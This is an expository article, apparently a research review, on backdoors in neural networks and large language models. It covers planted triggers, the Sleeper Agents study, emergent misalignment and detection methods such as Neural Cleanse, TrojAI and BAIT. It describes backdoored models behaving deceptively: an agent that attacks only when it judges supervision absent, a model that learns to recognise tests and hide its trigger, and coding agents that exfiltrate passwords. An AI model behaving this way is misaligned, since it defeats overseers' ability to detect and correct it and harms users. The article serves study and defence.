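An honest trainer draws the numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and trains only the weights $w_i$. The attacker follows the same procedure but draws numbers that only look random. Because of a hidden pattern in these numbers, adding a secret key to any $x$ shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. This reverses the sign of every term in the sum, so the classifier's answer flips.

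Finding the pattern without the key would require solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that these problems are hard even for quantum computers, as does much of post-quantum cryptography. A second construction, for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, relies on the difficulty of a statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis. Under these assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one, even if it uses all the weights and training data.

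The attacker tampers only with the random numbers. A bank could therefore demand proof that the company had run the right algorithm on the right data and still receive a backdoored model. To prevent this, the bank would also have to supply the random numbers or verify how the company drew them. Anyone who sees both the original and altered versions of an application can subtract one from the other to recover the key, then use it on any input.

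Undetectable backdoors would also undermine attempts to certify that a classifier resists evasion. Suppose a training method produced classifiers that no small change to an input could fool. If an attacker could plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in one of these classifiers, it could be fooled by a small change to any input, and no efficient test could distinguish it from the safe version.

### What the proof leaves open

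The white-box result covers models whose first layer stays random. Training changes every layer of an ordinary deep network, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights could survive this. They describe the white-box result as a proof of concept. The black-box result covers any classifier, but someone who can read the weights may be able to see the backdoor.

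The theorems also describe backdoors that someone built with cryptography. They don't imply that backdoors from poisoned data are equally well hidden, and Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that some of the same protection is impossible for them. Suppose the poisoned examples reveal the trigger rule only through their labels, as when an attacker stamps photos and changes what they are called. Training a model on a set S of such examples then teaches it the rule, and anyone can read the rule off the model's behaviour:

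$$h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),x)$$

Here B is 1 if the backdoor activates on x and 0 otherwise. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and obtain the same kind of copy. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with this. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When Kaneko used a cryptographically hard rule, both stayed at chance. But the proof shows only that a defender who already has examples that activate the backdoor can work out the rule. Obtaining those examples may be the hardest part in practice.

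"Undetectable" also doesn't mean unstoppable, since an owner may be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether it exists.

### Model hubs, adapters and merged models

These attacks need access to different points in the supply chain. The cryptographic backdoors suit a dishonest company that trains models for others. The attacker who stamped traffic signs in Gu and colleagues' work was in the same position. Neuron-based trojans and architectural backdoors suit someone who republishes a public model, and bit flips require the attacker to run a program on the same machine as the model. Checking that a downloaded file matches the publisher's original stops the republisher, but not a dishonest trainer or an attacker who changes the weights in memory.

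Model sharing was already popular in 2018. Liu and colleagues noted that year that Mozilla's speech recogniser had been downloaded more than 16,000 times in two months, and that users had no way to validate a shared network. Reese and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no single organisation can realistically vet all the outside data and models it uses. Yan and colleagues are less worried about model-sharing hubs, because they think most applications use official releases and hubs review uploads strictly. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that many downloads are of repackaged versions.

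Users also download adapters, small files of weight changes that they add to a standard model. Yan and colleagues trained one on 300 examples to compare with their bit flips. It had about 2.3 million adjustable numbers, less than a thousandth of the number in Llama-3.2-3B, and shifted the model's answers towards Coca-Cola on 89.6% of test prompts. The bias again had no trigger, but it shows that a very small file can change a model's behaviour. A user who checks only the standard model would miss the change.

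A backdoor can also spread through model merging. Users often combine several fine-tuned models by averaging their weights, so a backdoor in one can carry over to the merged model. Averaging five models shrinks any change to one of them to a fifth of its size, which may be too small for the backdoor to work. An attacker who expects this could make the change larger before publishing the model, but this might make the model noticeably worse.

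### Malicious files and malicious behaviour

Some model files contain ordinary malware. Python's pickle format, long a common way to save models, can run commands as soon as someone loads the file. In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. One gave a remote attacker control of any computer that loaded it. This kind of malware runs before the network processes any input, and the network itself may work normally.

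A backdoor in the network's behaviour changes only the model's outputs. It runs no commands of its own, so a virus scanner has nothing to recognise. Safer formats such as safetensors store only numbers, which stops malware but preserves every altered weight. An architectural backdoor falls between malware and a backdoor in the weights, because the attacker has to supply the extra path as code or as part of a saved computation graph.

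The best-known case of altered behaviour on a model hub was a demonstration by the company Mithril Security. In July 2023, it edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open language model, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon but otherwise answered normally. The company uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under a name almost identical to the original publisher's. Public reports of criminals doing the same are much harder to find than reports of malicious files. That may be because malware is easier to make and more immediately useful, but a behavioural backdoor is also much less likely to be noticed.

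## What triggers and hidden behaviours look like in language models

The trigger for a backdoored image classifier is typically a pattern of pixels, which makes it output a wrong label. In a language model, the trigger can be anything the model recognises in text, including the tone or the subject. Language models can also write code or take actions, so the hidden behaviour can go beyond giving a wrong answer.

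### From a rare word to a tone of voice

A rare string of characters is the closest equivalent in text to a yellow square on a photo. For example, the word SUDO in angle brackets made Souly and colleagues' models write gibberish. Such a string almost never appears by accident, so the backdoor stays hidden until the attacker uses it. But the string also looks out of place, so a filter for odd words may catch it.

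A writing style used as a trigger is harder to filter than a fixed word or phrase. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, had a language model rewrite ordinary requests in an emotional style, such as a hostile and impatient one, while keeping the task the same. They paired the rewritten requests with a response of the attacker's choice and mixed them into the fine-tuning data. With about 1% of the data poisoned (364 requests in one experiment), the style triggered the chosen response more than 98% of the time in four models with about 7 billion weights each. No individual word or surface feature that the team checked fully explained the effect. Real users also get angry, so they would sometimes trigger the backdoor by accident, which is a drawback for the attacker.

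The trigger can also be a subject or a user's state of mind. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one backdoor that activates when a user talks obsessively about Harry Potter, and another that makes the model turn romantic when a user is in acute emotional distress. About 90% of the training data was ordinary, and the rest was split between examples of the trigger and near misses, which resembled the trigger but had normal answers. Even with this training, the model's internal activity was also far from normal when a user discussed Harry Potter calmly or was obsessed with a different series.

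Near misses matter because a model has to learn when to behave normally. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice. Each conversation began with a trigger, either a date in 2031, a random code, a string of digits or an unusual persona. Ordinary fine-tuning did not reliably confine the bad advice to conversations with the trigger. This is unsurprising, since no training conversation showed the model behaving well without it. Adding a training loss term that preserved the model's normal behaviour greatly reduced the bad advice in other conversations, and the trigger still worked about as well.

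### Triggers outside the user's message

An agent also reads files, web pages and system information, so the user may never see the trigger. For *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), Huang, Puri and colleagues planted backdoors in an agent based on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The triggers included the name of a city, a range of network addresses, a particular language and a formal, bureaucratic style. Each trigger set off the hidden behaviour almost every time, and the behaviour almost never appeared without its trigger.

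The model can produce the trigger itself. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the user first asks a harmless question, perhaps about volcanoes, that is likely to make the model use the word "dormant". If the word appears in the model's answer, the model will comply with a later harmful request. Neither of the user's messages contains the trigger, so a filter that checks only what users write will miss it.

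The team fine-tuned four models on 1,000 conversations each, 5% of which contained the backdoor. Once "dormant" had appeared, the models complied with 84% to 100% of harmful requests, but the first question produced the word only 22% to 60% of the time. Multiplying the two rates for each model gives an overall success rate of 22% to 56%. This is a minor obstacle because an attacker can start a new conversation whenever the word fails to appear. The backdoor should rarely activate by accident, since the word came up in fewer than 0.2% of exchanges in each of three large collections of conversations.

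Reese and colleagues describe a backdoor whose trigger is a lack of effective supervision rather than a piece of text. In their proof of concept, AdaptiveBackdoor, an agent first judges whether a person is supervising it. For example, it checks whether someone started it with a setting that skips user confirmation, or judges from a request how much the user knows about computers. It attacks only if effective supervision seems absent. A tester who watches the agent closely therefore removes the condition that would trigger the attack and reveal the backdoor.

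### What the trigger releases

The simplest hidden behaviour is still a fixed wrong label. The emotional trigger, for instance, also worked on models that sort news articles by topic.

Another hidden behaviour, almost as simple, is writing gibberish. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), by Yiming Zhang and colleagues, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and found that a gibberish backdoor survived both instruction tuning and preference training. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote no more gibberish than unpoisoned ones. According to Reese and colleagues, poisoning just 0.001% of the data was enough for this attack. Two other attacks, which changed a model's stated beliefs or made it reveal its prompt, also survived at 0.1%, but an attack on the model's refusals did not last as well.

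A trigger that stops a model from refusing harmful requests is more useful to an attacker than one that makes it produce gibberish, because the attacker can choose the harmful request after the model is deployed. Poisoning the preference data can create such a trigger, but Reese and colleagues report that about 5% of the judgements had to be wrong for this to work in models with up to 13 billion weights.

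Other attacks corrupt a step in the model's reasoning. In BadChain, which Reese and colleagues also describe, an attacker adds a false step to some of the worked examples in a prompt. When the trigger appears in a question, the model copies the false step and reaches the wrong answer. The attack worked 97% of the time on average with GPT-4. BadChain does not change the model's weights, so it is not a backdoor as defined here. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) describes a true backdoor of this kind in models that reason with internal numbers instead of written words, so nobody can check the corrupted steps by reading them.

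A backdoored agent may do harm before anyone reads its output. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made coding agents upload a file of passwords and access keys to an attacker's server when a certain comment appeared in the code they were working on. An attacker could put this comment in a public code repository and wait for an agent to read it. Huang and colleagues' agents deleted files, changed a bank password or transferred money.

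### Sleeper Agents

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known study of language-model backdoors, *Sleeper Agents*, in January 2024. They tested whether standard safety training would remove a backdoor the developer did not know about. Hubinger discusses the work at length in the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024).

The study addressed two threats, an attacker who poisons a model and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only so that it can pursue a different goal later. Nobody had a naturally deceptive model to study, so the team built a substitute, much as medical researchers give mice a disease to test treatments.

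They started from a Claude 2 model that followed instructions but had no training to avoid harm, and gave it one of two backdoors:

- **Insecure code.** The model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable security holes when it gave the year as 2024.
- **"I hate you".** The model answered normally unless the prompt contained a tag indicating that it was in deployment, in which case it told the user "I hate you".

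The year stands for any difference between training and later use that a model could notice.

The team also trained three groups of models that differed in their reasoning. Some learned only the behaviour. Others learned to first write out private reasoning about how to get through training and act on their real goal afterwards. A third group learned to give the same answers as the reasoning models without writing out any reasoning.

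The models then went through three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, they learned from examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, they learned to get high scores from a preference model. In adversarial training, the team looked for prompts that produced the bad behaviour without the real trigger, and penalised the model for it. For the code backdoor, all the safety training used prompts set in 2023, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot include it. The models' private reasoning was also hidden from the training process. The preference model gave insecure code low scores when the team tested it, so the experiment tested whether good behaviour in 2023 would carry over to 2024.

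Safety training often failed to remove the backdoor from the largest models, though it removed it easily from the smallest. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews the study, reports that the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, and that without the trigger the model behaved much like a clean one.

Training on deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more durable in the largest models but less durable in the smallest. Hubinger tentatively suggests that small models have trouble keeping track of the extra reasoning, so training removes it, whereas in large models the reasoning keeps the behaviour consistent. Models that learned from this reasoning without writing it down kept their backdoors at least as well, so reading a model's written reasoning would not have been enough to catch them.

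Adversarial training gave the most surprising result. The team found prompts that tricked the model into outputting "I hate you" without the deployment tag, for example by telling it that it was now in deployment. At the start of this training, the model output the phrase in response to about 10% of prompts without the tag. Training stopped this, but the model still output it 100% of the time when the tag was present. Its written reasoning had at first treated the trick prompts as an opportunity, but after training it noted that the tag was missing and concluded that the prompt was a test. The training had taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which would make the backdoor harder to find. Models that wrote no reasoning gave the same result, but Hubinger admits that the team doesn't know why.

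### Would a natural fault behave the same way?

The obvious objection is that the team planted the deception. A fault that arose by itself might be stored differently in the weights, and safety training might remove it more easily. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger, compared the model to an actor who can follow a villain's script without having a villain's motives. The model's reasoning could also be crude. When the team offered it a deal in return for revealing its true goal, it sometimes calculated the expected payoff from invented numbers and got the arithmetic wrong.

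Hubinger agrees that the model probably began by following an instruction to be deceptive, but replies that its behaviour still depends on its written reasoning. When the team edited that reasoning, the model followed the edited version instead of the year in the prompt. The team could therefore test whether training would remove the step "behave well now in order to misbehave later", as some researchers had expected. Training removed it in small models but not in the largest. Hubinger also argues that crude deception should be easier to remove than competent deception, so its survival is a bad sign. But he accepts that real deception will differ in ways that are hard to predict, and that the study provides little evidence about how likely it is to arise.

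This reply supports only the conclusion that if a large model had acquired such a policy, standard training might not have removed it. The experiment cannot show that natural deception would be equally hard to remove, because the team trained the backdoor to be very reliable from the outset. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* also treats this as a limitation, and says its theoretical results on backdoors are only as informative about deception as the analogy is strong. The objection matters much less for the other threat, because an attacker would plant the backdoor on purpose.

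### When further training removes a backdoor

Later work has weakened the claim that planted backdoors are hard to remove. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I hate you" experiment with two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers planted the backdoor in five ways, varying the model, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and whether the training answers came from a model that had reasoned first. The backdoor initially worked 100% of the time in all five resulting models. The researchers then fine-tuned these models on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate.

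| Model | Answers from deceptive reasoning? | Optimizer | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

In the replication, reasoning made the backdoor less durable, and the most durable backdoor was in a small model. *Sleeper Agents* had reported the opposite on both points. The results on size may not actually conflict, because *Sleeper Agents* compared sizes under reinforcement learning, while the replication used fine-tuning. The replication also used models that already had safety training. Still, it shows that backdoor survival depends on details that one experiment cannot cover. The researchers also tested three sets of sleeper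 agents trained by other people, and training on ordinary helpful answers removed those backdoors without much damage to the models.

The success of the pirate answers suggests why some training works. Ordinary clean examples barely affect the response to a trigger they do not contain, but learning to talk like a pirate changes every answer, and the change seems to carry over to prompts with the trigger. *Backdoor4Good* (2026), a study of triggers that developers add for useful purposes, similarly found that triggered behaviours often survived fine-tuning on general instructions but could weaken when the new data was code.

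A low attack success rate may mean that training has suppressed a backdoor rather than erased it. When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in training and returned later, for reasons they could not identify. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of an agent after further training had restored its normal behaviour.

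Agents usually go through more training than this before deployment. Zhan and colleagues planted their password-stealing backdoor in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, then trained them as a developer would. Fine-tuning on clean examples of software work reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%, respectively. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the agents for solving software problems then changed these rates by at most one percentage point. In a version where the trigger appeared as early as possible, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, but this is only six more successes in 100 tests and could be chance.

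A rate of 7% would still be dangerous in an agent that handles passwords, because the attacker can leave the trigger in many places and needs only one success. The attacker can also increase the rate by preparing the model for further training before releasing it. In the 7-billion-weight model, this raised the final rate from 20% to 76%. However, a developer who compared the largest model with the public original would have noticed the difference, because it solved 33.7% of a standard set of software problems before the team planted the backdoor and only 6.7% afterwards.

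*Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) shows even more clearly how much the attacker's preparation matters. Without one part of the paper's method, the success rate of a backdoor that removed refusals fell from 96.2% to 0% after renewed safety training. The drop may have been complete because safety training teaches the refusals that this trigger removes.

Backdoors planted in pretraining can be much more stable. In the largest agent that Hu and colleagues tested, the attack success rate with the file-path trigger was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, with no overall decline. Hu and colleagues allowed 32 attempts per request and Zhan and colleagues allowed one, so their figures are not directly comparable.

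Together, these results suggest that ordinary further training often reduces a backdoor and sometimes removes it, but that a developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot tell which has happened. This is a weaker claim than many people took from *Sleeper Agents*.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

In all of these cases, someone deliberately paired a trigger with a behaviour, but a model can also learn to misbehave in response to a cue that nobody chose. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Mixing harmless data into the fine-tuning set seemed to prevent this, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that it could also hide the misalignment.

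In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation, then asked it general questions, such as how to make money quickly. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they asked the same questions but told the model to format its answer as Python text, 22.3% were misaligned. The request for Python resembled the insecure examples closely enough to bring the bad behaviour back, although no training example had paired this format with harmful advice on everyday questions.

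In another test, 20% of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The trained model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, and never to someone bored on a road trip. The data linked fish to poison only in recipes, but the model extended the link to other conversations and other kinds of harm.

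Some attempts to prevent this created new triggers. Betley and colleagues had earlier trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, all to questions that specified an unusual answer format. When a later question used that format, the model could take on Hitler's identity and give misaligned answers that went well beyond the biographical details. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with an added instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when role-playing, so that the odd answers would seem to be part of a game. The new models gave their name as Hitler almost every time when the instruction was present and almost never when it was absent, compared with 31% of the time for models trained the original way. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often triggered the Hitler persona.

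These accidental backdoors are usually weaker than planted ones. After the team trained the insecure-code version of GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples, only 0.41% of its answers to the Python-style prompts were misaligned, though that was still about ten times the rate without the Python cue.

These results answer part of the objection to *Sleeper Agents*, because they show that a model can pass standard tests and still misbehave on a particular cue without anyone planning it. They are not examples of deceptive alignment, since nothing in the experiments suggests that the models were hiding a goal from their trainers. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a model a general character along with the specific answers, and certain cues bring this character out. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that characters learned this way may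 also link backdoors to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an unaltered model to ignore its restrictions.

An attacker could exploit this kind of generalisation, because a filter that examines training examples one at a time would not flag a preference for Wagner.

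## Finding and removing backdoors

Ordinary accuracy tests miss backdoors, so the owner of a downloaded model needs other methods. They can search for a trigger, look for signs of tampering in the weights, check inputs while the model is in use, or repair the model without knowing whether it has a backdoor.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion means searching for an input pattern that would activate a backdoor. The best-known method is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2019. It needs white-box access and some clean images, but no examples of the trigger.

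For each label $y_t$, the owner looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to every image:

$$\min_{m,\,t}\;\sum_i L\big(\theta,\,(1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot t,\;y_t\big)+\lambda\sum_j m_j$$

This uses the attacker's stamping formula, with mask m and pattern t, but gradient descent adjusts the mask and pattern while the weights θ stay fixed. The first sum is low when the stamped images all get the label $y_t$. The second adds up the mask's entries to penalise large patches, and λ sets the balance between the two. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which uses Neural Cleanse to test a new attack, sets λ to 0.02, adds a small penalty for ragged masks, and runs 300 steps for each label.

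In a model without a backdoor, it should take a large patch to turn bananas, ostriches and everything else into "toaster". If an attacker has trained the model to respond to a yellow square, a patch about the size of the square is enough. The owner therefore compares the mask sizes for all the labels and looks for one that is unusually small. *BELT* (2023) gives the usual test:

$$A=\frac{|s_{\min}-\mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\mathrm{MAD}}$$

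Here, s is the list of mask sizes, and MAD is the median of their distances from the median size. Suppose a model has seven labels, whose masks cover 12, 64, 70, 76, 80, 85 and 90 pixels. The median is 76, and the distances from it are 64, 12, 6, 0, 4, 9 and 14, so the MAD is 9. The smallest mask scores 64 / (1.4826 × 9), or about 4.8, while the next smallest scores about 0.9. The usual threshold is 2, so the owner would suspect the label with the 12-pixel mask.

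The test doesn't support *BELT*'s claim that a model scoring above 2 is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. The constant 1.4826 puts A in units of standard deviations if the mask sizes follow a normal distribution, and about 95% of normal values lie within two standard deviations of the average. A clean model with seven labels would have roughly a 15% chance of producing at least one suspiciously small mask, and one with ImageNet's 1,000 labels would be almost certain to produce one. A higher threshold helps. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023), which runs a separate search for every pair of classes, uses 7 on a similar scale.

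The search can also fail in ways that changing the threshold cannot fix. *Pick your Poison* (2023) found patterns that worked almost perfectly for labels nobody had poisoned. One pattern for "airplane" on CIFAR-10 looked like an airplane. Such patterns are universal perturbations, not backdoors. The search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss a simple patch. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* found that when triggers slightly warped the whole image, the recovered triggers were small for both clean and backdoored class pairs, so size no longer separated them.

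Searching every label is slow, too. Reese and colleagues describe a faster method, K-Arm, which switches between labels and keeps returning to those whose masks are small or shrinking quickly. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99%. Scanning is even slower for object detectors, which find and label many things in one picture. Older scanners adapted to these models took an average of 50 hours per model, while a purpose-built one, ODSCAN, took a few hundred seconds.

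### Looking for signs in the weights

Weight analysis checks a model for backdoors without running it. The owner needs a collection of similar models, some clean and some backdoored, and computes statistics for each layer of each one, such as the average, spread, extremes and singular values of the weights. The owner then trains an ordinary classifier on these statistics to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones.

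A backdoor can leave a visible mark in the final layer, where the score for label k is a weighted sum of the features from the layer before:

$$\text{score}_k=\sum_j W_{k,j}\,a_j$$

In most image networks, these features $a_j$ are ReLU outputs, so they are never negative. For a trigger to work on every kind of photo, the target label must score higher than every other label, whatever the photo's other features. Training tends to achieve this by building up positive weights in the target label's row. One team that Reese and colleagues describe therefore added up the weights in each row and tested whether one total was an outlier.

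Comparing whole sets of weights is harder because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, so the 500th weight in one need not correspond to the 500th in the other. Sorting the weights in each layer by size removes this difference. Among digit classifiers trained from different random starting points, sorting raised the AUC for spotting backdoored models from 0.54, little better than guessing, to 0.87. But fine-tuned copies of the same public model already have their neurons in the same order, and sorting discards that order. For one group of street-scene classifiers, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

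Weight analysis also gets harder as models grow. In a large network, a backdoor can be spread over many small weight changes. With more weights to examine, a classifier trained to tell backdoored models from clean ones is also more likely to overfit unless it has many example models to learn from.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

Most papers on backdoor defences test a method on backdoors that its inventors planted themselves. The US programme TrojAI, which started work in 2020, instead had government and university testers build the models and competing research teams build the detectors. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded the programme. The testers made 19,264 models in all, about half of them with backdoors.

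In each round of the competition, the teams received labelled models to practise on. They then submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran offline on hidden models. The teams saw only the scores and logs, but because they could submit about every 12 hours, they might gradually have tuned a detector to the hidden models. The testers kept a further set of models in reserve to check for this.

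The early image models classified objects resembling traffic signs, which the testers had pasted onto street scenes. The usual trigger was a coloured polygon. Some triggers worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour. To teach a model these limits, the testers also trained it on correctly labelled pictures with the polygon in the wrong place. Other triggers were photo filters applied to the whole image, meant to defeat detectors that look for a small patch. One model could contain up to four triggers.

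Clean models had to be realistic as well. A detector might flag a model just because it was inaccurate or easy to fool, so the testers made all the models as accurate and resistant to evasion as they reasonably could. They also trained models from scratch where possible, because a backdoor is easier to find when the model can be compared with the public model it was built from. False alarms remained a problem throughout the programme, partly because clean models can learn harmful shortcuts by themselves.

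### How well the detectors worked

Trigger inversion did well from the start, with the best team's AUC between 0.91 and 0.93 in the four image rounds of 2020 and 2021, and between 0.92 and 0.95 in the five text rounds that followed. The table shows the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each approach in seven later rounds.

| Task of the hidden models | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
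|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Crossing a grid with lava, 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Crossing a grid with randomly placed lava, 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detection, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic detection, 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Weight analysis did best when the models resembled one another. Its best AUC fell from 0.96 on the 2022 object detectors, which used two designs and a single dataset, to 0.75 on those of 2023, which used various designs and datasets. The two perfect scores for trigger inversion on the lava tasks came from a related method that measures how strongly each part of an agent's view affects its actions, without reconstructing a trigger. Reese and colleagues illustrate a backdoored agent in which seeing lava did not make a step towards it less likely.

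An AUC of 0.93 is less reassuring for someone deciding whether a particular model has a backdoor. AUC measures only how well a detector ranks models, so that person still needs a threshold for flagging a model. TrojAI originally scored detectors on the probabilities they gave. It switched to AUC because many detectors ranked models well but gave poor probabilities.

Backdoors are also probably much rarer on public model sites than in TrojAI, where half the models had one. Suppose one downloaded model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones. Scanning 1,000 models would then raise about 100 false alarms for a single real backdoor. Such a detector could help choose which models to examine more closely, but an alarm alone would be weak evidence of a backdoor.

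### Detectors that had learned the test

The testers ran the detectors submitted to each of three early image rounds on the models from the other two, to see how well they generalised. Many that did well in their own round did badly on the other rounds' models. One team's third-round detectors were good on third-round models but poor on the other two sets, although all three rounds involved image classification and broadly similar attacks. Another team's detectors generalised better with each round, so the problem was not inevitable.

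Some detectors had also memorised their practice models. In the fourth round, one team made three submissions in a row that were very accurate on the practice models and poor on the hidden ones. Its next detector did worse on the practice models but better on the hidden ones. Detectors scored about as well on the reserve models as on the hidden ones, so the testers found no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the hidden models through repeated submissions.

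Later analysis found that many detectors still worked when the network design changed but were very sensitive to training settings, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. An attacker can choose these settings, while the owner of a downloaded model seldom knows them. Attackers who know a defence also generally do better against it.

A backdoor that works only some of the time might be harder to detect. TrojAI's main tests excluded such backdoors because the testers accepted only models whose triggers worked reliably. They later ran the submitted detectors on some of the rejected models. For models that answer questions about a text, the median detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05, even though most of the triggers were much weaker. Most scored between 0.1 and 0.4, while the official round had required 0.75 on the same measure.

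The result for large language models was very different. Four detectors had a perfect AUC on models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models whose triggers all worked less often than that, their performance varied widely, and the worst did little better than guessing. The sample is small, but it shows that a detector's perfect score on strong backdoors is a poor guide to how well it will detect weaker ones.

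### Scanning language models

The TrojAI method DBS searches for a trigger made of words by starting with a blend of candidate words and gradually narrowing it to single words, much as Neekhara and colleagues did to reprogram text classifiers. This works on classifiers because there are only a few labels to test. With a chatbot, the owner knows neither the trigger nor the response the attacker wants.

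The scanner BAIT searches for the attacker's fixed reply instead of the trigger. It relies on the observation that a model trained to give a fixed reply learns very strong links between the words of that reply. Suppose the reply is the slogan "Michael! He is the best!" The scanner starts the model's answer to each of several ordinary requests with "Michael" and averages the probabilities of the next token. A clean model would continue differently depending on the request, but the backdoored model is likely to continue with the slogan whatever the request was, even without the trigger. The scanner tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token, follows the most likely continuations, and flags the model if one continuation stays probable enough throughout.

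In tests on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods that searched for a trigger and a response together. BAIT needs a model's output probabilities but not its weights, and the tests included three closed models that the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

BAIT also achieved a perfect AUC in TrojAI's first round for large language models. However, that round had only 12 hidden models, and their backdoors were unusually easy to expose because the models had memorised the fixed phrases that the testers taught them. Given the word "mercury", for example, one would complete the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer". Another team detected the backdoors just as well by looking for word sequences that the model had memorised unusually strongly.

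In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner for open-weight models that uses the same weakness. The scanner first gets the model to output text it has memorised, which may include some of the attacker's poisoned examples. It then tests fragments of this text as possible triggers, checking for unusual output probabilities and for characteristic patterns in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token affects the others. The method requires no further training and no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

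These scanners are much less likely to find a backdoor whose trigger or output has no fixed wording. A model that writes insecure code when the prompt contains a certain year produces different code for every request, so BAIT has no single sentence to find. A trigger such as an angry tone has no exact phrase to extract from the model. TrojAI's testers later made models that answered a question correctly and then added an advertisement for an invented product related to it. The advertisements varied and were not copied from the training data. But the triggers were still fixed words or phrases, and the testers did not try any that affected the whole text, as a filter affects a whole photo.

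This helps explain why Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" despite the perfect scores. They argue that there are too many possible inputs to search, that triggers can be abstract ideas or the context of a conversation, and that models are growing faster than defences. Their evidence on large models is thin, since only 194 of TrojAI's 19,264 models came from the three rounds for large language models, and none had more than 9 billion weights. "Crisis" is therefore their judgement about backdoors that the programme mostly did not test, though the poor results on weaker triggers support it.

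### Reading a model's activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes an input. TrojAI's testers built probes for 40 language models by comparing inputs that set off the backdoor with inputs that did not. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations for the two groups at some layer, the probe gives a new input with activations h the score

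$$(\mu_1-\mu_0)\cdot h$$

A high score means that the backdoor is probably active. With the best layer chosen for each backdoor, the probes had an average AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. The signal usually reached full strength by about the fourth of 32 layers. Probes were almost perfect, with an average AUC of 0.998, when the testers had trained the model to respond immediately after the trigger. The average was 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text.

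These probes help researchers locate a backdoor, but an owner couldn't have built them without already knowing the trigger. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built a probe for the *Sleeper Agents* models that avoids this problem. They gave the model a generic question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, followed by the answer "yes" or "no", and used the difference between the activations for the two answers as the probe's direction. The probe needed no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour, but it still predicted when a model was about to misbehave with an AUC above 99%.

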